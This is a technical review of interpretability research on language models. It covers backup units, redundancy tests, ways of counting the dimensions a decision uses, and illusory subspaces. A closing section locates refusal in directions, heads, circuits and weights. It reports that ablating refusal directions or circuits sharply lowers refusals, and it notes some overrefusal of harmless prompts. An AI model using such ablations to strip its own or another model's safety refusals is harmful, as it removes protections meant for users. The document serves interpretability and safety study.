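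Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 fit their account, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A unit only needed a slope reliably different from zero to fit, so the count is little evidence that the responses are linear. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 provide a better test. They predicted the average contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), but a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the squared error, and the responses leveled off beyond the full swap.

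A line is therefore an approximation that holds within the natural range of activations, but it is still evidence against the idea that these units switch on suddenly when the core fails. Gong and colleagues also found a gradual increase. As they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

There is also independent evidence that layers oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, what each layer added tended to partly oppose what the previous layer added. In Llama 3.1 8B, this opposition strengthened almost linearly as the earlier layer was amplified. The paper found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this opposition can't explain the backups there.

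### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten heads they tested in later layers, seven fit the account, all with negative slopes. One of the two negative heads from *Copy Suppression* had by far the steepest slope. Several documented backups also had negative slopes, and they conclude that these are counterweights too.

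But a negative slope doesn't show that a unit opposes the signal in the intact model. Suppose a core unit adds 10 to the metric, and a second unit responds to it with a slope of −7. If the second unit's intercept is 7, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 7 once the core is neutral, so it is a dormant backup. If its intercept is 0, it subtracts 7 in the intact model and nothing afterward. Neutralizing the core costs 3 either way, but the other ablations differ:

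| Second unit | Loss without the core | Loss without the second unit | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Counterweight | 3 | −7 (a gain) | 3 |

In GPT-2 small, removing the eight documented backups reduces performance by 0.30 in the intact model and by a further 1.02 after the name movers are removed. As a group, the backups behave more like the first row, while the negative heads behave more like the second. The dose account describes how both kinds of unit respond, but that doesn't mean they are the same mechanism.

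A standard ablation gives each prompt a different dose, which might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one name mover's output with its average, the dose fell outside the natural range for 40% of prompt pairs. They didn't repeat the experiments on ordinary text, so nobody knows how much of the noise this explains.

The account also doesn't rule out layer normalization as a cause. Layer normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they swapped signals, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does. They say this result doesn't carry over to deletion. Self-repair on the name task therefore still seems to have at least two causes, backups that contribute more and negative heads that subtract less. In many other cases, rescaling by layer normalization seems to be a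 third.

### Testing for redundancy

A simple check is to ablate the top-ranked units together and compare the damage with the sum of their individual effects. Testing all pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint ablations, while conditional co-ablation with three name movers needs 283 evaluations beyond the intact baseline. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy, because if any one of three units is enough, removing two changes nothing. It makes sense to add any backups to the primary set and repeat the search until no candidate's effect grows much.

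Extra damage from a joint ablation isn't always a sign of redundancy, because two changes that push the stream the same way can do extra damage whatever information they remove. Kousar and Zia compared joint ablations in vision models with shuffled changes of the same size that kept the alignment between the blocks' changes. These controls reproduced most of the extra damage for adjacent pairs of blocks, but much less for all blocks of one type. A pairwise test on neighboring units therefore needs such a control.

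Conditional co-ablation ranks units by how much their effects grow when the primary set is ablated, so counterweights, whose effects shrink, rank near the bottom. Ablating a counterweight in the intact model strengthens the decision, so keeping the sign of each unit's effect on the decision metric helps identify them. Measuring at several doses, such as 1, ½, 0, −½ and −1, then shows whether a unit's contribution changes steadily or jumps. Dose measurements require paired prompts. When these aren't available, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

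Redundancy also changes the shape of an ablation curve. Compare a decision to which ten units each contribute a tenth with one that needs any one of three units, where the other seven are idle:

| Units | Distributed decision | Redundant decision |
|---|---|---|
| One removed | 90% remains | 100% remains |
| Two removed | 80% remains | 100% remains |
| Three removed | 70% remains | 0% remains |
| Only one kept | 10% remains | 100% remains |

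The table assumes that the ranking puts the three interchangeable units first. Single ablations give all ten units in the redundant case a score of zero, so their order is arbitrary. If one of the three comes last, the decision stays the same through nine removals and looks very robust, even though it depends on only three units.

Real curves are less abrupt because backups are only partial. In GPT-2 small, 89% of the margin remains after removing the three name movers, and 49% remains after removing all eleven heads. Adding up the individual effects would predict 74% for all eleven. A removal curve that gets steeper even though the units ranked strongest were removed first is therefore a reason to look for backups.

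## Counting the dimensions that carry a decision

Ablation curves count units such as heads and neurons. How many directions of activation space a decision occupies is a separate question, because a hundred heads can all write along the same direction. Researchers count dimensions in three ways, which can give very different answers:

- the variance count, or how many dimensions activations vary in from prompt to prompt
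- the sensitivity count, or how many dimensions the output responds to
- the intervention count, or how many dimensions an experimenter has to change to flip one decision

### Variance, sensitivity and intervention

To get the variance count, a researcher records a layer's activations on many prompts and computes their covariance matrix $C$, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions of variation, called principal components, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The participation ratio is then

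$$\text{PR}(C) = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The formula is the same as for units, but this version doesn't depend on the basis, because rotating the axes leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The sample still affects the result, since activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 dimensions. The result also depends on which values go into the formula. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025), for example, applies it to a matrix's singular values. Variances of 9 and 1 give a ratio of 1.2, while their square roots, 3 and 1, give 1.6.

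The sensitivity count starts from the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix of the rates at which each output logit changes with each coordinate of the activation on prompt $x$. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, average the product $J^\top J$ over prompts:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]$$

The effective rank of $\Sigma$ counts the dimensions. It uses the same formula as the effective number, $2^H$, but $H$ is now the entropy of the eigenvalues after each is divided by their sum.

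Suppose a layer has four coordinates that vary independently, with variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1. The model's three output scores equal the second, third and fourth coordinates. The decision depends on whether the second coordinate is positive.

| Count | Result | Coordinates involved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (participation ratio) | 1.06 | almost entirely the first |
| Sensitivity (effective rank) | 3 | second, third and fourth |
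| Intervention | 1 | second |

The first coordinate accounts for 97% of the variance but has no effect on the output. Keeping only enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance would therefore retain that coordinate and discard everything that affects the decision. Counting dimensions by variance or by intervention gives about one in both cases, but the two counts refer to different directions.

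A variance count can still be a useful starting point. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models name a concept from a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". In Llama 3.1 70B, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance rose sharply in the middle layers. They then found a subspace that the middle and late layers share, choosing its size with a permutation test. They removed the part of each activation inside this subspace, or kept only that part, and compared the results with those for random subspaces of the same size. They conclude that the model's predictions depend on the subspace, but finding the smallest subspace that controls a decision takes a different experiment.

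### Sweeping the rank of a learned subspace

The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced to replace a brute-force search for the part of a network that represents a variable. DAS learns a subspace of a chosen rank $k$, meaning one with $k$ dimensions. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on two prompts that lead to different decisions, the experimenter replaces $h$ with

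$$h + PP^\top(h' - h)$$

where the $k$ perpendicular, unit-length columns of $P$ span the subspace. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was.

A rank sweep then works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and collect pairs of contrasting prompts.
2. With the model's weights frozen, train $P$ by gradient descent so that the swap flips the decision.
3. Measure how often it flips the decision on new pairs.
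4. Repeat for ranks 1, 2, 4 and so on, and for random subspaces of each rank.

The intervention count is roughly the rank at which the learned curve levels off, provided that curve is well above the random one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns the number of dimensions during training, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for it.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran such a sweep in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Their prompts give an object two colors, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting, and then mention the object again. The decision is which color the model gives. In Qwen2.5-3B, they swapped activations at layer 34 of 36 and counted how often the answer changed to the painting's color.

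| Subspace swapped | Answers with the painting's color |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference of means | 58.3% |
| Learned, rank 1 | 88.3% |
| Learned, rank 2 | 96.7% |
| Learned, rank 4, 8 or 16 | 100% |

The difference of means, which is the average activation for one kind of context minus the average for the other, did no better than a random direction. Steele and colleagues attribute the random direction's high score of 58.3% to the painting's color leaking through whatever direction they swap, so only the margin above that score counts. By that measure, rank 1 provides 72% of the possible control and rank 2 provides 92%.

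Across three random seeds, the rank-1 result varied from 88% to 100%, so "four or fewer" is a safer conclusion than any exact number. In single runs on Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, one dimension was enough.

The random baseline needs many draws. When Steele and colleagues added the difference of means to the activations instead of swapping along it, 48% of answers flipped. Adding each of 20 random directions of the same length flipped between 16% and 58%. Three single draws at one layer ranged from 2% to 57%. With only one of those draws for comparison, the same result could have suggested that the difference of means strongly controls the answer or that it has no control at all.

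The count also depends on how varied the prompts are. A subspace trained on hypothetical contexts ("if things were different") also controlled the choice in contexts about beliefs, fiction and the past. This transfer worked about as well at rank 4 as at rank 8, but noticeably worse at rank 2 in Qwen and Pythia. Controlling the choice across several kinds of context therefore takes about four dimensions, though one can be enough for a single kind. A sweep on one narrow type of prompt may give too low a count for the decision in general.

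These results come from small models and simple prompts. Layer 34 is also close to Qwen's output, where a choice between a few color words may need few dimensions no matter how the model made that choice. This is less of a concern for the other two models, where the swaps were a little past the middle of the network.

### Subspaces that exploit dormant pathways

A subspace trained to flip a model's decision may not be one the model uses to make it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. Its input is a number $x$, its hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it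 could change the output but is always zero.

An original input of 1 gives hidden activations $(1, 0, 1)$, and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. We swap in the second input's activations along the diagonal direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The part of the difference that lies along this direction is $(2, 2, 0)$, so the swap produces $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for an input of 5, although the unit that carries the signal hasn't changed. The disconnected unit's variation determined the size of the change, and swapping along the diagonal applied that change to the dormant unit.

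Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (the task about Mary, John and the drink). They trained single directions to control the model's information about which name came first. One was in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found contributes little to the task, and the other in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would eliminate it.

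| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its unread part | 14% | 128% |

The "unread part" of the MLP direction is what the block's output matrix discards. That matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 coordinates, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space are disconnected from the block's output. The learned MLP direction depended mostly on its unread part, while the residual-stream direction hardly changed without it.

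A rank sweep at the MLP block could therefore show substantial control at rank 1 even if the block contributes almost nothing. Higher ranks don't solve the problem, because Makelov and colleagues found a slightly stronger illusion with 100-dimensional subspaces. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

A November 2026 study shows how common such effects are. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $w$ is the gradient of the decision metric, the effects are approximately

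$$\text{one direction } d: \; (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad \text{whole activation}: \; w \cdot \Delta$$

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole swap. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the others together push the output the opposite way. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole swap has an effect of 1, the best direction has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. With $w = (0, 1)$, the whole swap has no effect, but the best direction has an effect of 0.5.

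In six models with up to a billion parameters, directions trained with the usual loss had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect but the whole swap had no significant positive effect. Most of those effects were small, and their median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire prompt. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the effect of the whole swap.

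This makes it harder to interpret the failure of the difference of means in Steele and colleagues' study. Outside the indirect object task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that difference-of-means directions had 88% of the whole swap's total effect. A learned direction may succeed where a difference of means fails because the averages missed the model's mechanism, or because the model carries little of the decision at that site. Steele and colleagues cite the transfer between contexts as evidence that their subspace isn't just a good fit to the training data, but a dormant pathway that all the contexts share could transfer too.

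Several controls help:

- Swap the whole activation at the same site. A learned subspace with a much larger effect is probably doing something the model doesn't. This check misses the three-unit example, where both swaps give 5.
- Remove the part of the subspace that later weights can't read. In the three-unit example, only the dormant unit remains, and swapping it changes nothing. The check is harder in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found no direction that every later unit ignores. They had to rely on what was already known about the circuit.
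- Hold attention patterns fixed. This removed 58% of the total excess in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments.
- Test the swap in other contexts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example of an intervention that has no effect in one context and flips the output in another.

It also helps to record the change in the logit difference, because flip rates can't exceed 100% and so can hide an excess.

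Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these subspaces are illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive, desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The three-unit network partly supports the first point. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one, but they argue that a rotation in a real model would have to mix separate components. For counting dimensions, this dispute matters less than the whole-activation comparison, which measures how much of the effect the model produces on its own.

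### The causal dimensionality study

In a May 2026 study, Sarkar and Deka try to measure a sensitivity count for general text. They estimate that layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B uses about 1,990 of its 2,304 dimensions. They define the count as the effective rank of $\Sigma$, which is reasonable, but their evidence for the estimate is weak.

They considered that the exact calculation required too much computation, so they counted sparse autoencoder features instead. They used attribution patching to estimate each feature's influence on the output, with 200 prompts and seven dictionaries of increasing size. They set a threshold that 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary passed, and applied the same threshold to the other six.

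| Features in the dictionary | Features above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The estimate of 1,990 is where a curve fitted to the last four counts levels off. The counts show no sign of flattening, since the last doubling of the dictionary nearly doubled the count. The 95% bootstrap interval is 545 to 5,130, with an upper end more than twice the possible maximum of 2,304. Dividing by 2,304 gives the fraction of dimensions in use, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.2. The fraction is therefore as uncertain as the count, although Sarkar and Deka argue that it is more robust because two kinds of curve put it at 0.77 and 0.86.

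A more basic problem is that counting features isn't the same as counting dimensions, because several features can lie along almost the same direction. With another set of dictionaries, the count reached 28,801. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder, which decides which features are active, with a random one raised the count from 328 to 3,040, even though Gemma hadn't changed. In a test with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders recovered none of them in 24 runs.

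Even a perfect count of directions above a threshold can exceed the effective rank, so it is not the lower bound the paper takes it to be. For example, if the eigenvalues are 100, 1, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the count is 4 but the effective rank is 1.2.

The participation ratio of about 280 has a similar problem. Sarkar and Deka computed it from the features' attribution scores, not from the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, so it is an effective number of features.

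They also report identical counts of 328 for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. As they acknowledge, this follows from the method, because they reset the threshold for each model to select 2% of its 16,384 features. Their better evidence is that the 9B model's threshold selects 336 features in the 2B model. That suggests the influence scores have similar distributions at one dictionary size, but it doesn't show that the two models use the same number of dimensions.

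The remaining result is that larger dictionaries add highly influential features relatively slowly. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of active features grew 15.6-fold, while the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold (95% interval 3.86 to 4.91). Growth was similarly slow at stricter thresholds. This doesn't hold for weakly influential features. At a tenth of the original threshold, the count grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features, and the result failed the robustness test that Sarkar and Deka had registered in advance.

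Sampling could make it practical to estimate $\Sigma$ directly. If $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each logit, a single backward pass gives $g = J^\top u$. The average of $gg^\top$ over many draws and prompts approaches $\Sigma$. Estimating the effective rank reliably would take many more draws than the layer has dimensions, but tens of thousands of backward passes are feasible for a model of this size.

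### Many dimensions overall, few for one decision

Even if Gemma uses most of its dimensions on general text, a single decision could depend on very few. Sarkar and Deka's Jacobian has 256,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and they average over unrelated prompts. A decision metric is one number, so its gradient on any one prompt is a single direction. More dimensions matter only if that direction changes from prompt to prompt, or if large changes to the activations have effects that the gradient doesn't capture. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, in models that don't cap their logits, the direction just before the output barely changes when the metric compares the same two answers on every prompt.

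Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the model makes 900 unrelated yes-or-no decisions. Each decision depends on its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and every decision depends on its direction equally strongly. The sensitivity count over all the decisions is 900, while the intervention count for each one is 1.

Steele and colleagues found a small example of this separation. They gave Qwen a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the color the model reported did so every time but never changed who received the object. A subspace trained to change the recipient also worked every time, and it changed the reported color in only 32% of cases. The two subspaces were nearly perpendicular, even though both outputs depended on the same color. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the color subspace changed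 the recipient 49% of the time.

A high dimension count on general text is therefore not evidence that refusal is spread over many dimensions. Similarly, a rank of 1 on one kind of harmful request does not show that a single direction controls refusal for every kind of harmful request.

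## Where refusal is computed and stored

Researchers have applied most of these measurements to refusal, counting the directions that control it, the attention heads that produce it, the connections in its circuit, and the weights that transfer it between models. The results range from one direction to more than 20,000 connections. Many are compatible because they are counts of different things, but a few are hard to fit into any simple account.

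### One direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction strongly influences refusal in every chat model they studied. They computed it as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Weakening this direction made the models refuse less often, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. Refusal became the standard example of a decision that occupies one dimension, although finding one direction that influences refusal doesn't rule out others.

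Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others by training directions instead of averaging activations. They found whole regions of activation space, which they call concept cones, where every direction influences refusal. A cone consists of all the combinations of a few basis directions $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ with weights that are zero or positive:

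$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

A cone excludes negative weights on its basis directions because they would push the model away from refusing. The basis directions are perpendicular, so a cone with five of them covers five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, especially in smaller models.

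Perpendicular directions can still interact, because nonlinear layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other equally present at every layer $\ell$:

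$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the normal activation and $x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation with $\mu$ ablated. Several directions nearly passed this test and still influenced refusal. Ablating them together had a larger effect than ablating one.

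Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms, but their test can't quite establish that. A model could detect dangerous vocabulary along one direction and malicious intent along another, then add the two in a later layer to decide whether to refuse. Ablating either detector would leave the other unchanged, so the two would pass the test even though both act through the same final signal. Makelov and colleagues showed that trained directions can also work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this by showing that changes to the prompt can alter how strongly one of their independent directions is present.

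### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. In February 2026, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate difference-of-means directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals to assist with crimes, to give professional advice, to answer incomplete questions and to do things the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

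Yet the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the model's activations. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever of the eleven directions was added. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Some directions produced warnings about harm, while others made the model say that it lacked a body or didn't understand the question. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob for refusal.

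The rates are so close to 100% that they would hide most differences in strength. In Qwen-7B-Chat, however, the direction for incomplete questions produced refusals on only 50% of the prompts that called for them, compared with 93% to 97% for the other ten directions. Ablation separated the categories more clearly. After Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A direction computed from all eleven categories affected a much wider range of refusals.

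Both results could come from one shared signal. Let $m$ be a shared refusal direction and $e_i$ a direction specific to category $i$, all perpendicular and of length one, and let each category's measured direction be

$$r_i = \frac{m + e_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5. Adding any of them moves the activations along $m$ by 71% of the distance added, so strong steering looks the same for every category. But ablating $r_i$ removes only half of a signal along $m$, because the share removed is the square of the cosine between $r_i$ and $m$, which is 0.71. The remaining half may be enough for the model to refuse.

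Differences in topic may also have lowered the cosines. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for topic with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt calls for a refusal because the model can't know the answer, another because answering would be unsafe, and the other two are answerable versions of these. For example, a request for a phone number might name a fictional person or a real private one. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, at the layer where they matched best.

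A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their answerable versions was 80% to 86% accurate on unknowable requests, but a probe trained on unknowable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe ones. Son and colleagues suggest that models compute the decision to refuse first and the specific reason in later layers.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found a sharper separation in Gemma-2-9B-IT between refusals of harmful requests and refusals to reveal information about the model itself, such as its system prompt. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Ablating 250 sparse autoencoder features aligned with the harmful-request direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals about the model itself at 100%. Ablating 250 features aligned with the other direction reduced refusals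 about the model itself from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts. The drop to 35% was also largely a change in wording, because the model replaced many formal refusals with evasive answers that revealed little more.

Joad and colleagues, in contrast, found that the categories share most of their features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose firing rates best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. But many of these shared features may barely distinguish refusals from answers, because the lists are long. The autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used at the same layer has only about 91 features active at a time.

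### The heads and MLP blocks that write the signal

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) measures how much each component of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, adds along the refusal direction. The measurement applies to layer 16 of 32, at a formatting token just before the model's answer.

The residual stream is the sum of what each component adds to it, so its projection onto the refusal direction can be split into one term per component. OLMo-3 rescales the outputs of its attention layers and MLP blocks before adding them to the stream, and the terms have to account for this. They added up to 3.05 times the true projection when the rescaling was ignored, and 0.9999 times when it was included.

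| Components | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest head | 11.7% | heads' total specificity score |
| Top ten heads | 45% | heads' total specificity score |
| Top 67 heads | 80% | heads' total specificity score |
| All MLP blocks | 38% | amount written by all components |

The percentages for heads and for MLP blocks are shares of different totals. Reblitz-Richardson ranks heads by "channel-matched specificity", which is close to the amount a head writes along the refusal direction. For the strongest head, the specificity is 0.756 and the amount written is 0.742. Heads as a group supply 62% of everything written along the direction, so if the two scales were fully comparable, the top ten heads would supply about 28%.

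The count of 67 may be somewhat high because the scores seem to have been summed as absolute values, which can inflate such counts. One of the top ten heads works against refusal, and the published scores add up to 45% only if its score counts as positive. Even so, the result indicates that the decision is fairly distributed. The 67 heads are about 12% of the 544 that could have written to the stream by the end of this layer, at 32 heads per layer.

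These are direct contributions, so they exclude indirect effects and don't show how much refusal would change if a head were removed. To find out what information the signal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with handling them honestly. Swapping only the component along a "harm" direction produced 31% of the effect on the refusal signal that swapping the whole activation did. Swapping only a 16-dimensional subspace for moral content produced 24% of the full effect on refusal, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgments.

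The paper concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a perception of harm and make little use of the model's broader moral knowledge. The first claim has weaker support than the second, because about two thirds of the effect on refusal lies outside the harm direction. Most of what the refusal signal depends on therefore remains unidentified. The gap between refusal and moral judgment is also uncertain, because a related comparison of the two on 42 pairs had a confidence interval that included zero. Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result in a similar test, where moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal at layer 12.

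The models also differed in the layer at which the decision became fixed. In OLMo-3, replacing harmful content with harmless content at layer 16 still weakened the refusal signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same replacement weakened the signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no reliable effect at layer 16. A reasoning model can decide even later, during its reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted false reasoning that a harmless request was dangerous, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused all seven requests tested, a change that measurements at the end of the prompt would have missed.

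Activations at the formatting token before the answer varied mainly along a few dimensions, with participation ratios of 8.6 to 14.7 across four models. These ratios estimate how many dimensions the variance is spread across, not how many refusal uses. In OLMo-3, activations varied less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of random comparison directions.

### The size of the refusal circuit

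Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, counted the connections instead. They studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its decision as the log-odds of refusing at the end of the prompt. Their comparison run used the same harmful request with the refusal direction ablated throughout the model, rather than a harmless request. The ablation lowered the log-odds from 4.9 to −12.6.

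They searched for circuits in two ways. In the direct search, they used EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients method described earlier, to rank connections across the whole network. In the two-stage search, they first looked for connections that rebuild the activation's projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, then for later connections that turn the activation at that layer into a refusal, and joined the two sets.

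| Connections | Faithfulness, two-stage search | Faithfulness, direct search |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |
| 21,605 | – | 86.5% |

The two-stage circuit needed about half as many connections to reach a similar faithfulness. Part of this advantage may come from the requirement that the 21,605-connection direct circuit form complete paths from input to output, while the smaller direct circuits contained only the highest-ranked connections. When the model wrote full answers, the 10,699-connection two-stage circuit refused 91% of harmful requests, and a direct circuit of the same size refused 52%. The intact model refused 98%, and the model without the refusal direction refused 31%.

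The reported circuit sizes depend heavily on the faithfulness threshold. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu set it at 85%, which the circuit with 8,699 connections missed by 0.13 percentage points. A threshold of 70% would have given a two-stage circuit a quarter the size of the reported one.

The two-stage circuit has 699 connections before layer 15, out of 260,956 candidates, and 10,000 after it. In this model, rebuilding the signal seems to take far fewer connections than turning it into a refusal, but the two halves had different targets. The first had to reproduce a single projection, while the second had to reproduce the model's preference for refusing.

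Another experiment gives the best evidence that many connections act through one dimension. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated the 3,000 highest-ranked connections before layer 15, which lowered the log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −9.7. Ablating each of three matched random sets lowered them only to between 4.6 and 4.7. They then restored only the activation's projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, which raised the log-odds to 4.1 and recovered 94% of the loss.

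The test is partly circular, because the researchers chose those connections for how well they rebuild the same projection. The comparison run also differs from the original only in that the refusal direction is ablated, so connections that support refusal in some other way would get low scores and stay out of the circuit. The experiment shows that one dimension carries almost all the effect of these connections, but not that it carries everything that leads Qwen to refuse.

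### The weights that store refusal

Signals and circuits describe computation while the model is running. Researchers can also test which weights a model needs in order to acquire another model's refusals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (August 2026) copied weights from models with safety training into models of the same architecture without it. They copied from RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from a safety-tuned Llama model into Llama-3.1-8B.

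The experiment used up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks. The safety-trained model refused all of these prompts and the other model answered them all, so a score of 30 meant a complete transfer.

| Model pair and benchmark | Refusals with attention weights copied | Refusals with MLP weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
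| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

Copying MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights in every comparison. In a larger test on the RealSafe pair, MLP weights restored 61 refusals out of 100, compared with 8 for attention weights. The model with copied MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the one with copied attention weights refused 2.

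But MLP blocks contain far more weights than attention layers do. In the RealSafe architecture, the ratio is about seven to one. The MLP weights in any four layers number about 815 million, almost the same as the 822 million attention weights in all 28 layers. Zong and colleagues also copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, and these tests can serve as a rough matched control:

| Prompts | All attention weights | Average four-layer MLP block | Best four-layer MLP block |
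|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 3.6 | 7 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Larger set (100) | 8 | 7 to 8 | 13 |

For the same number of weights, attention restored about as many refusals as a typical MLP block. The control is imperfect because the attention weights are spread over the whole depth of the model. Still, MLP weights may have restored many more refusals in this pair mostly because there are more of them.

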